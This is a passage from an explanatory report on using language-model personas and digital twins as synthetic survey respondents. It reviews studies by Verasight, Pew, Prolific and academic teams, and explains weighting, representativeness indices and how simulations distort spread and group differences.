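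A builder can instruct the model to give more "don't know" answers. In a later experiment, Verasight used a prompt that set the share of these answers at 2–5% for presidential approval and 18–35% for obscure policy questions. The results may look more realistic, but the builder has then largely set the "don't know" share, so comparing it with a human survey reveals little about the model.

### Verasight's four experiments

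Verasight's June 2026 study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, contains the most direct test of whether more personas make a simulation more accurate. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) reviewed three earlier experiments and added a fourth. They measured error as the average gap between the simulated and human percentages across the answers to a question.

The first experiment, which included the zoning question, came within about four points on Donald Trump's approval rating. For the second, reported in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) gave each persona the real respondent's voting record and opinion of tariffs, and switched to a newer model, GPT-5. The best set-up came within a point on voting intention for Congress but was the least accurate on Trump's approval. When the personas had the most information, the simulation was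 off by 11.3 points on opinion about immigration. The third experiment, by Morris and Leff, covered 52 questions on subjects from politics to health care and had an average error of 14.5 points. The error was 29 points on whether workers who are skilled with AI face less risk of losing their jobs.

For the fourth, the company tried to build the strongest simulation it could. It drew 1,000 personas from a large US census survey and added facts about their neighbourhoods. It then used statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to assign each persona a party, an ideology, a past vote, a view of its finances and a main source of news. No persona copied one person's answers, so these were not digital twins in the strict sense. GPT-5.4 estimated how likely each persona was to give each answer to 16 questions, and the company weighted the results as it would a normal poll.

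The average error was 6.6 points. It was 6.8 with 500 personas and 6.7 with 5,000. For a random sample of people, the same increase would cut the maximum margin of error from 4.4 points to 1.4. A seller who reported those margins for the simulation would be claiming a threefold gain in precision, although the average error fell by only 0.1 points.

Accuracy depended much more on the question. The error was 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress and 2.1 on Trump's approval, close to what Verasight would expect from a fresh poll of 1,000 people. Pollsters ask both questions constantly, so a buyer could already look up a poll, and party loyalty largely determines the answers. Errors were larger on newer or less familiar subjects: 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 11.0 on a choice between tax cuts and social spending, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about an American military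 strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Errors within each party were larger still.

Making the model reason step by step about each persona reduced the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Anthropic's Claude made almost no difference, and adding current news made most answers less accurate because the personas' answers all moved towards the briefing. Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the error to the assigned attitudes and the remaining 3 to the language model. This split is rough because errors from two sources need not add up, but it suggests that better data on people's attitudes would reduce the error.

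Verasight has a commercial interest in simulations failing, and it measured error as disagreement with its own survey data. Its prompt may also have made the results worse. Four of the five worst questions were on subjects that the prompt singled out as ones many Americans had never considered, where "don't know" should often be the most likely answer. A simulation built by someone else might do better on those questions. However, Verasight published its prompts and gave the simulation the advantage of using the same interviews that supplied the benchmark. The finding about the number of personas depends least on trusting Verasight, because any seller can run a simulation with 500 personas and again with 5,000 and compare both with a human survey.

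### How far real surveys fall short

Sellers of simulations can fairly reply that real surveys are not ideal random samples either. Mercer and Lau (2023), in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, measured how far such surveys depart from the ideal. They gave the same Pew questionnaire to 29,937 American adults from three randomly recruited panels and three opt-in samples, then compared the weighted results with government data on 28 subjects such as employment, health and voting.

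The random panels had an average error of 2.6 points, although only 1.4% to 7% of the people originally selected took part. The nonresponse formula implies that, on most of these subjects, willingness to answer surveys had little to do with the answer, at least after weighting. Voting was the exception, because people who vote are also more likely to answer surveys. All three panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, even though the weighting took account of volunteering and voter registration. Two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the true turnout.

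The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average. They overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. Between 6% and 9% of their respondents said they had received at least three of four government benefits in the past year, which is true of about 0.1% of adults. Mercer and Lau blame these errors on "bogus respondents", who are after the reward and say yes to almost everything.

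An average error of 5.8 points is close to the 6.6 points of Verasight's simulation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Pew checked mostly facts against official data and Verasight checked opinions against another survey. Still, a buyer whose only alternative is a cheap opt-in panel might reasonably wonder what human respondents add. Electric Twin paid for a comparison of seven sampling services that appeals to such buyers. It used answers from 7,755 people in Britain, and *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the synthetic results closely matched those from the human panels. However, at least two of those panels were opt-in, and a simulation that matches a panel with errors of several points may share those errors.

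Bogus respondents are also hard to remove from opt-in panels. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three screening methods on 11,114 people surveyed just after the 2024 presidential election. Trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as using an invented social network called Fizzypress, flagged 18% of the sample. A commercial prescreening service flagged nearly half. The third method kept only the 36% whom Pew could match to a national voter database.

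Before screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions. Trap questions reduced that share to 1% and prescreening reduced it to 2%, but matching to the voter database raised it to 12%. Matching removed many genuine respondents because they had declined to give their names and addresses, and it kept many of the fake ones.

Screening out bogus respondents made the sample's election result less accurate. The unscreened sample had Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, only two points below Trump's true share. Trap questions moved the result to a three-point lead for Harris, and prescreening to a six-point lead. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and bogus respondents had hidden the imbalance because they often claimed to have voted for the winner. If Mercer had judged the sample by its election result alone, the unscreened version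 would have looked best. Similarly, a simulation that gets one well-known total right may still be unreliable.

AI is adding to the problem. Pew Research Center warns that bad actors use it to fake survey responses at scale. Mercer found that about 1% of the written answers in the 2024 sample were probably AI-generated, and subtler ones may have escaped notice. Trap questions catch careless people because someone who clicks yes to everything will also claim to have visited the International Space Station, as 10% of Mercer's sample did. A language model's personas would probably all answer no, because the model has learned that almost nobody has been there, so a simulated public would pass the test more easily than a sample of real people.

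## Weighting to census figures

Every survey of people has too many respondents from some groups and too few from others. Pollsters correct this by weighting to census margins, and the simplest method is post-stratification. The pollster divides the population into cells, each a combination of demographic traits, such as women under 30 with a degree. The pollster then gives each respondent a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

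In this invented survey on licensing AI training, the cells are three age groups:

| Age | Share of population | Share of sample | Weight | Support among people | Support in a simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 30% | 10% | 3.00 | 60% | 50% |
| 35 to 59 | 40% | 30% | 1.33 | 70% | 62% |
| 60 and over | 30% | 60% | 0.50 | 80% | 74% |

True support is 0.3 × 60% + 0.4 × 70% + 0.3 × 80%, or 70%. The raw sample gives 75%, because the oldest group favours licensing most and its share of the sample is twice its share of the population. Weighting counts each respondent under 35 three times and each one aged 60 or over as half, which brings the result back to 70%.

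Weighting reduces precision somewhat because the weighted estimate depends heavily on a few young people. Statisticians measure the loss by the design effect, calculated here by dividing each cell's squared population share by its sample share and adding the results. The design effect is 1.58, so 1,000 respondents give about as much precision as 630 from a perfectly balanced sample. Good surveys lose much less precision. For 3,488 people drawn purely at random, the largest possible margin of error is 1.7 points, and Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives 1.8 points for a June 2026 poll of that size.

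Post-stratification requires a population figure for every cell. Where the census does not supply one, pollsters use raking, which adjusts the sample to one trait after another until all the totals match the population. Suppose a sample of 100 contains 10 men and 30 women without degrees, and 40 men and 20 women with degrees. In the population, half are men and 60% have no degree. The pollster first raises the weight of people without degrees until they make up 60%. Most of them are women, so men now make up only 42% of the weighted sample. Raising the weight of men to correct this lowers the share without degrees to 57%, so the pollster alternates between the two traits until both totals are right. Raking uses no population figures for combinations of traits, so the share of male graduates may still be wrong.

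Like the adjustment for nonresponse, both methods assume that, within a cell, those who answered think like those who did not. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer at every age, they might push support up by four points in each age group, to 64%, 74% and 84%. The weighted result would then be 74%, and the sample would still match the census perfectly. In general, the bias that remains after weighting is:

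remaining bias = Σ (population share of the cell × error within the cell)

Weighting puts the correct population shares into this sum. It does nothing about the errors.

The last column of the table shows a simulation with perfect population shares. Every weight is 1, and the total is 0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 62% + 0.3 × 74%, or 62%. The remaining bias is 0.3 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−8) + 0.3 × (−6), or −8 points. Weighting to the census cannot remove this bias because the sample already matches the population. A builder could reach the true 70% by giving the oldest personas more than twice their census share, but every group's figure would still be wrong and the sample would no longer match the population.

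### Why personas always match the census

When a pollster compares a human sample with the census, the two may not match, because the sample depends on who answered. When a builder draws personas from a census table, comparing them with that table only checks whether they were drawn correctly. Comparing full combinations of traits can still catch clerical mistakes, such as implausible combinations created by drawing each trait separately. But the comparison can't validate the personas' opinions, because the census doesn't record opinions.

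Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a standard score for how well a sample matches a population:

GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |share of sample − share of population|

The sum runs over all cells. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score of 0.7 means that 30% of the sample would have to move to other cells to match. In the invented survey above, the differences are 20, 10 and 30 points, so the human sample scores 0.70, while the simulation scores 1.00. After weighting, the human sample gives exactly the right answer, but the simulation is eight points off.

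Hadfield and Konya applied the index to Global Dialogues, a survey of public attitudes to AI that recruits about a thousand people online per wave from 50 to 70 countries. Over seven waves, the survey scored 0.99 on gender, 0.83 on continent and 0.60 on country. It averaged 0.34 on the combination of country, gender and age, which has 2,699 cells. Hadfield and Konya rate any score below 0.4 as poor.

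Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a sample of a thousand people cannot match the population's proportions across 2,699 cells. In simulations of ideal sampling, the highest achievable score averaged 0.79 for a sample of 1,000 and 0.87 for 2,000. Global Dialogues therefore gets about 43% of the highest score achievable at its sample size. Even large random-sample surveys score below 0.22 on detailed global demographics if they cover few countries, so a low score does not mean that a survey was done carelessly.

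The ceiling hardly matters for personas, because a builder can keep generating them until every cell has its proper share and the index is as close to 1 as they like. Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting the design effect alongside the index, but a simulation would also have a perfect design effect, since all its weights equal 1. On these measures, a simulated global public would be rated "excellent" while a survey of real people in 60 countries would be rated "poor". Hadfield and Konya warn that a high-scoring sample can still give biased estimates if the people in each cell are unusual for that cell. The corresponding danger with personas is that the model's answer for the cell is wrong.

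Weighting cannot make up for a country where a survey reached nobody, because there is no respondent whose weight the pollster could raise. A simulation can include personas from that country, but this is an improvement only if the model's answers at least roughly reflect what people there think. Otherwise the personas hide a lack of evidence that an empty cell would have shown.

Pollsters sometimes estimate opinion in cells where they have few respondents. In multilevel regression and post-stratification, a statistical model estimates support in every cell, and the pollster weights the estimates by census share and adds them up. A simulated public uses the same arithmetic, but the pollster's method is more credible because the regression is fitted to people's answers to the question being studied, and the pollster can hold some of those answers back to measure its errors. A language model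 that receives only a census row and a new question has no such answers to draw on.

### Errors within groups

Pew's September 2026 study tested simulated answers while holding the makeup of the sample nearly constant. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) describes how Pew gave a language model the demographic profile and earlier answers of each member of its panel and had the model complete new questionnaires as that person. As a group, these digital twins therefore matched the human sample on everything in the profile. Their results still differed from the human results, which shows that matching the sample's composition was not enough.

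They did not, and Smith found the twins especially error-prone for groups including Republicans and Black adults. The result for Republicans agrees with the tests by Shor and colleagues. Another chapter of the study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

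Errors like these can leave the national total unchanged. In the invented survey, suppose a simulation exaggerates the differences between age groups and puts support at 48%, 70% and 92%. The figure for the youngest group is 12 points too low and the figure for the oldest is 12 points too high. Because the two groups are the same size, the errors cancel and the total is still 70%. A client who checked only the total would find no error, and might then dismiss young people as opponents of licensing when 60% of them support it.

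A group's size also affects how much an error in its figure changes the national total. In Verasight's first test, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the simulation exaggerated Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump by 15 percentage points, according to the news site Futurism. Black adults make up roughly an eighth of American adults, so an error of that size in their figure moves the national total by less than two points.

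The same test gave good results for the whole population on frequently asked political questions, but Morris and Leff (2026) recall in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of the largest errors may come from sampling error in the human survey, which had 1,500 respondents. A subgroup of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points. An average error of 10 points across all subgroups is harder to explain that way.

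Verasight's later, more elaborate simulation had the opposite fault to Pew's. Its average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, compared with 6.6 for the whole population. Morris and colleagues found that the model pulled every group towards an even split. If the errors for all three groups had been in the same direction, the overall error would have been about 12 points, so roughly half of the error must have cancelled out.

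This may also explain why the simulation did so well on Trump's approval rating. In a population split equally between Democrats and Republicans, 10% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans might approve of a president. A simulation that pulls both groups towards 50% might report 25% and 75%. Total approval would still be 50%, although the simulation would be 15 points off for each party. If both parties leaned the same way on a question, the errors would add up instead of cancelling out. In the invented survey, halving each age group's distance from 50% gives support of 55%, 60% and 65%, and the total drops from 70% to 60%.

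### Why some simulations exaggerate group differences and others flatten them

One likely cause is how the builder asks the model for answers. Suppose a model's best estimate is that 70% of one group and 40% of another would say yes. If the builder asks for each persona's most likely answer, everyone in the first group says yes and everyone in the second says no, so a 30-point gap becomes 100 points. If the builder asks for probabilities and the model's answers lean toward 50%, it might give 60% and 45%, which shrinks the gap to 15 points. Verasight's tests fit this account. In the first, the model gave the most likely response and exaggerated Black disapproval of Trump. In the later one, the model estimated the chance of each answer, and the gaps between groups shrank. However, the two tests also used different models and personas.

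The readout cannot be the only cause. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested both readouts on four models, two from Anthropic and two from Meta, using questions from the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For each question, it measured how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political leaning explains, from 0% (none) to 100% (all), among people and in the simulation. The typical share was too high in the simulation for every model and both readouts. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the simulations they explained up to 67%. For attitudes to gender roles, the share rose from about 10% to between 60% and 69%.

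This measure can rise because the groups move further apart or because answers within each group become more alike, so that a given difference between groups accounts for more of the remaining variation. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared the gaps between groups directly, and found that the simulations inflated them two- to fourfold. They also found that a team using the simulation to identify the group most strongly in favour of something would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and in most of the international ones.

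The inflated gaps may be partly due to sample size. The study used only about 100 personas per question, so a single group's figure could be based on a couple of dozen answers, while the human figures came from the full surveys. Percentages from small groups vary widely by chance, so the gap between the highest and lowest will look large even if there is no real difference. But the increase from 1.5% to 67% is too large for chance to explain.

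When Chen and colleagues asked the models for probabilities, the overall spread of answers on the American questions came very close to the human one. A buyer who compared the totals would have been reassured, even though the same simulations had invented a political divide over banks.

*Necessary for What?* found the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues gave models 15 demographic facts about a person and eight of that person's earlier answers, then had the models predict the person's answers to other questions. The data came from 1,000 members of Pew's panel and 1,513 Americans in an international survey on national identity. The models made groups look more alike than they were. They preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious affiliation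 and ethnic origin.

The same study tested where the simulated group differences come from. Wang and colleagues shuffled the demographic profiles, so that a prompt might pair one person's earlier answers with someone else's age, race and religion. They then sorted the predictions by the real person's group and, separately, by the group named in the prompt. If the model were predicting from the person's earlier answers, more of the group differences would appear when sorting by the real group, but most appeared when sorting by the group in the prompt. Wang and colleagues call this label-following, meaning that the model's answers depend more on the demographic label than on the individual.

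Another common way to validate a survey is to confirm that it reproduces known differences, such as Democrats and Republicans disagreeing about taxes. A model can pass this check by responding to the word "Republican" in the prompt, without any insight into the Republicans it is supposed to represent. Accurate population estimates are no better evidence of that insight. For the publicly downloadable models, most of the improvement in these estimates from adding a person's own profile remained when the researchers replaced the profile with an unrelated census record.

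Label-following might produce both patterns. Where the training text strongly links a group to an opinion, as it does for American parties on many political issues, the model would exaggerate the difference. Where the text contains little about a group's views on a subject, the model would have no basis for distinguishing that group from others. This is a guess, and Verasight's results are evidence against it as a full explanation, because its personas also had party labels and the parties still came out too similar. However, Verasight used statistical models to assign each persona a party, an ideology and a past vote. If these sometimes conflicted, the simulated parties would have been more mixed than the real ones.

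*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, from health and crime to technology use. Depending on the topic, the models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Differences in lived experience, such as access to services, tended to disappear. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that models preserve differences in savings and debts, but they also gave the models each person's earlier answers, which may have revealed that person's circumstances.

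A seller therefore cannot fix group results by scaling all the differences by a fixed factor, because the right correction changes with the topic and the model. Ratto's most damaging result is that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. That average comes from human respondents, so a builder without a survey could not use it, but the comparison shows how poorly the models reproduced differences between groups. Accuracy was also lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

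### Adding more traits

Pollsters often weight on more traits to remove more bias, though this reduces precision. If education affects both who answers and what they think, a survey that isn't weighted on education will be biased, and weighting it to recent enough census figures will reduce that bias. Adding traits to the personas in a simulated public may not bring the same benefit. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic fact at a time in otherwise identical personas and found that every demographic field affected the models' answers. Some of these changes don't match any difference among real people. Adding a trait therefore makes the personas resemble the census more closely but can also introduce false differences into their answers.

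Asking a model directly for the overall result may even work better than simulating a population. The survey platform Prolific asked 996 Americans about politics and consumer matters, then tried to reproduce their answers with a language model. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, simulating individuals with demographic personas tripled the error compared with asking the model for the overall result. Prolific makes money by supplying human participants, so it has an interest in finding that simulation works badly. Still, its finding is consistent with the formula above. A persona-based total is a sum of group estimates, and if models estimate groups badly, a direct estimate of the total avoids that problem.

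### Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

A Korean experiment shows directly that reweighting does little. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) took 640 personas from a collection based on Korean census data, four for each combination of sex, age, education and region. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to choose between two positions as each persona on eight policy questions, and compared the answers with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The average gap within demographic groups was 29 points, ranging from 21 for the best group to 40 for the worst.

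Each cell had the same number of personas, although Koreans are not evenly distributed across the cells. Weighting the personas to match the surveys barely changed the results, as one would expect if nearly all the error lies within the cells.

To see what the personas contributed, Jang and colleagues removed information from them step by step. These are the shares choosing the first position on five of the questions:

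| Question | People | No persona | Demographic traits only | Full persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: penalties (first position) or voluntary effort | 54% | 18% | 38% | 43% |
| Climate strategy | 70% | 1% | 89% | 97% |
| Work and family | 61% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Economic support | 56% | 0% | 15% | 11% |
| Housing | 53% | 49% | 97% | 98% |

Over all eight questions, the average gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with demographic traits and 31 with full life stories. The improvement with traits is compatible with Prolific's result, because Prolific compared personas with an estimate of the overall result, whereas the Korean model without a persona had to pick one side each time and mostly picked the same one. On housing, adding traits made the result worse, but the 49% without personas was probably luck. Without personas, the prompts differed mainly in the order of the two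 options, so an even split suggests that the model was choosing by position.

The Korean personas also failed to show which groups were more supportive than others, which would have been useful even if all the percentages were wrong. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the human difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. Many of the human differences were small and may have been due to chance, but even among the 39 that exceeded five percentage points, the personas got 14 right and 19 backwards, which is no better than guessing. On penalties for polluters, for instance, the oldest personas were the least supportive, with 32% in favour, while Koreans aged 60 and over were slightly more supportive than those under 30.

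Forcing a choice between two positions could have made the simulation look less accurate than it is. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the original questionnaires, with more randomness in the model's answers and with American personas, and the mismatch persisted. Across six models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the average gap ranged from 23 to 31 points, and none got the direction right in a majority of comparisons. All six ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but in Verasight's simulation reasoning reduced the error by only about a point.

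*Beyond WEIRD* (Shrestha et al., 2025), an earlier and more encouraging study, used GPT-4 to simulate participants from the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in policy surveys on sustainability, financial literacy and women's employment. On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the human ones in all three countries, but the simulated participants were more progressive and more financially literate than real people. If the errors for most groups are in the same direction, they cannot cancel out, and the total is wrong by about as much as the group figures are. The invented licensing simulation, with errors of 10, 8 and 6 points, has the same problem.

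The tilt was weaker in the two Gulf states than in the United States, but GPT-4 tended to be worse there at predicting which answers would be common and which rare, as measured by the correlation between human and simulated answers across the full set of questions. Researchers have done most of their testing in the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's people. A simulated global public on AI with a perfect Global Representativeness Index would therefore take about 96% of its answers from countries where much less is known about the simulation's errors.

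## Individual answers, spread of opinion and links between answers

A simulated public can get the national average exactly right and still misrepresent the people behind it. Suppose a government asks how strictly it should regulate the training of the most capable AI models, and compares two invented publics:

| Answer | Split public | Clustered public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new rules) | 40% | 0% |
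| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 (moderate rules) | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 (very strict rules) | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the clustered public, 60% of people want moderate rules and everyone else is one step away. In the split public, nobody wants moderate rules and 80% of people are two steps away. A minister who saw only the average would expect an easy compromise, but might instead face two minorities with strong views, each ready to campaign against the law.

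Support for a compromise also depends on how people's answers to different questions are related. Suppose 60% of adults support licences for AI training, 50% support public money for AI research, and a minister wants to put both in one bill. If the two opinions are unrelated, 30% of adults support both parts. But the same totals are compatible with any figure from 10% to 50%, so even a simulation that gets both totals right could be badly wrong about how many people support both parts.

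### Measures of individuals, spread and structure

Researchers calculate accuracy in two main ways. Some count how often a persona's answer exactly matches the real person's. Others measure how close the two answers are:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the answers) / (length of the scale)

Neither figure means much without a baseline. If every persona answers 3, the formula gives 0.90 for the clustered public and 0.55 for the split one, although the simulation contains no information about individuals.

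Correlation across people measures whether people who gave higher answers have personas that also gave higher answers. It can improve while accuracy stays the same. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Personas that answer 3 and 3 are each one point off, as are personas that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

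To measure spread, researchers divide the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means underdispersion, or too little variation. If a simulation produced the clustered public when the real one was split, the ratio would be 0.63/1.84, or 0.34. The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, compares whole distributions. It is the average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 1.4 steps on a scale that is four steps long.

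Constraint is how well a person's answer to one question predicts their answers to others. Researchers often measure it by the average strength of the correlations between pairs of questions, or by the share of variation in answers that a single underlying dimension, such as left versus right, explains.

### Why good guesses are too alike

The most accurate predictions of individuals usually vary too little, even if no language model is involved. Suppose the split public has two equally large parties, and 80% of one party's members answer 4 or 5 while 80% of the other's answer 1 or 2. A forecaster who knows only people's parties will keep the squared errors smallest by guessing each party's average, which is about 4.1 for one and 1.9 for the other. The standard deviation of these guesses is 1.08, compared with 1.84 among the people. The law of total variance describes what is missing:

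variance of answers = variance of group averages + average variance within groups

In this example, 3.40 = 1.17 + 2.23, and the forecaster's guesses include only the 1.17.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, found this trade-off in attitudes to AI. They had four language models answer as respondents to a 2024 European Union survey, and compared them with conventional statistical models trained on other respondents' answers. These are some of their results for an index of general attitudes to AI and digital technology, which runs from 1 to 4:

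| Method | Correlation with the real person | Error in the average | Ratio of standard deviations | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (conventional) | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | +0.07 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | −0.18 | 1.33 | 0.25 |

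The random forest predicted individuals best but produced only half the human spread. Claude predicted individuals best of the four language models but had the least spread among them, while GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the overall distribution. Grok's answers varied more than people's did, but they were too negative on average and fitted the human distribution worst. All four language models did worse on specific workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring staff or dismissing them automatically, where they overstated Europeans' hostility by 0.26 to 0.69 points.

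A model with a low ratio can therefore still predict well, but its answers cannot stand in for a population. *Answering the persona, not the person* separates variation between types of people from variation among people of the same type, using 14,000 personas, each copied from a respondent to the European Social Survey. Among the real people, the traits in the personas explained 19% of the variation in answers to 15 attitude questions. The same traits produced variation equal to 47% of the human total in GPT-5-mini's answers and 62% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A perfect forecaster would have produced 19%, so the models exaggerated the differences between types of people while leaving out most of the differences among people of the same type.

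Gemini's and GPT-5-mini's answers were closer to the typical answer for a person's profile than real people's answers were, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.55 respectively, against 0.44. Their correlations with the actual person's answers were only 0.28 and 0.26. Running the same persona again did not supply the missing individual variation, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the individual variation among people.

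A builder can recover much of the spread by asking the model for percentages instead of having it imitate people one at a time. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared both approaches on 84 policy questions for 20 demographic groups, using the older model GPT-4o mini. Standard deviations were too small by 0.42 on average with imitated individuals, and too large by 0.04 with stated percentages. The stated percentages also fitted the human distribution better in 77% of cases. But a builder cannot tell from separate percentages for licences and research funding how many people support both, so this method cannot answer the minister's question about the bill.

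### Digital twins in 19 new studies

Digital twins should capture more individual variation than demographic personas, because they are built from much more information about each person. Peng and colleagues tested this with an existing panel of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They preregistered 19 further studies, publishing their plans in advance, and gave the same tasks to panel members and their twins. They measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and likelihood of applying for a job. Many of the studies were new or unpublished, so GPT-4.1, the model behind the twins, could not have learned their results in training.

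The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for GPT-4.1 with no information about the person. Fourteen demographic facts raised the score to 0.746, and the rest of the 500 answers added only 0.002. When members of the same panel repeated a different set of tasks, they matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817. By that standard, the twins closed about a sixth of the gap between GPT-4.1's score with no personal information and people's consistency with themselves.

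The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.197. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the twins contained some information about who would give higher or lower answers. The detailed personas raised the correlation more than they raised accuracy. On the question about lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 outcomes, or 94%. They were closest to the answers of a persona with demographics only, followed by those of a persona with no personal information, and furthest from those of the people they were meant to copy. The twins' mean answers were off by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that a survey of about ten people would estimate a mean about as well.

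The study describes the twins as "funhouse mirrors" with five distortions: too little individuality, stereotyping, lower accuracy for some groups, ideological leanings (including one toward technology) and too much rationality. The excess rationality matters for technical policy because the twins tended to answer correctly whenever a question had a correct answer. A simulated public might therefore answer as if it understood a licensing proposal that many real people would misread.

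Switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve the overall results. Part of the problem may be the data, since 500 answers about personality and economic preferences may be little help in predicting whether someone will share an article. To check this, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model on the same personal data plus up to 650 people's answers to the new question. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this model did when trained on about 180 people, even though the twins had no answers to the new question.

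### Two-hour interviews

If the main limitation is the data, more relevant information about each person should help. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each person.

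Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview. On the General Social Survey, they gave the same answer as before 79.5% of the time. No simulation can be expected to match people much better than they match themselves, so researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure. An earlier version of the study became known for a score of 85% on that scale. The scale flatters weak simulations, though, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. The last column here shows how far each method gets from that baseline towards people's own consistency:

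| Basis for the answer | Exact matches | Divided by people's consistency | Progress beyond the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35.0% | 44% | none |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

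Demographic personas were hardly better than no personas, while combining interviews with survey answers closed two thirds of the gap. Most of the benefit came from having some of a person's own words. When the researchers removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The additional information did not help in the economic games, where none of the simulations predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

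Park and colleagues reply directly to the criticism by Peng and colleagues. They first reproduced it with demographic personas, which agreed with a persona that had no personal information 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the order reversed, to 64% and 73%. They then measured eight distortions, including these:

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | People |
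|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Earth mover's distance, in steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variation explained by one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Richer data closed roughly half or more of the gap on each of these measures. The fuller personas were still too consistent, as correlations between answers to different questions were roughly 75% stronger than among people. The excess rationality in the economic games did not shrink.

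The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Park and colleagues mostly predicted answers to a social survey from other answers to the same survey and from an interview about similar subjects. They estimate that participants stated the answer to about one question in ten during the interview and gave grounds for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues predicted responses to new tasks from data that were often only loosely related to them. Peng and colleagues also used an older model, so comparing the two studies does not show how much the interviews contributed. But comparisons within Park's study, which hold the model constant, show that the interviews clearly help.

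Three of the study's researchers, including Park, founded the simulation company Simile, and a fourth holds shares in it. They collected the data before founding the company but revised the paper afterwards.

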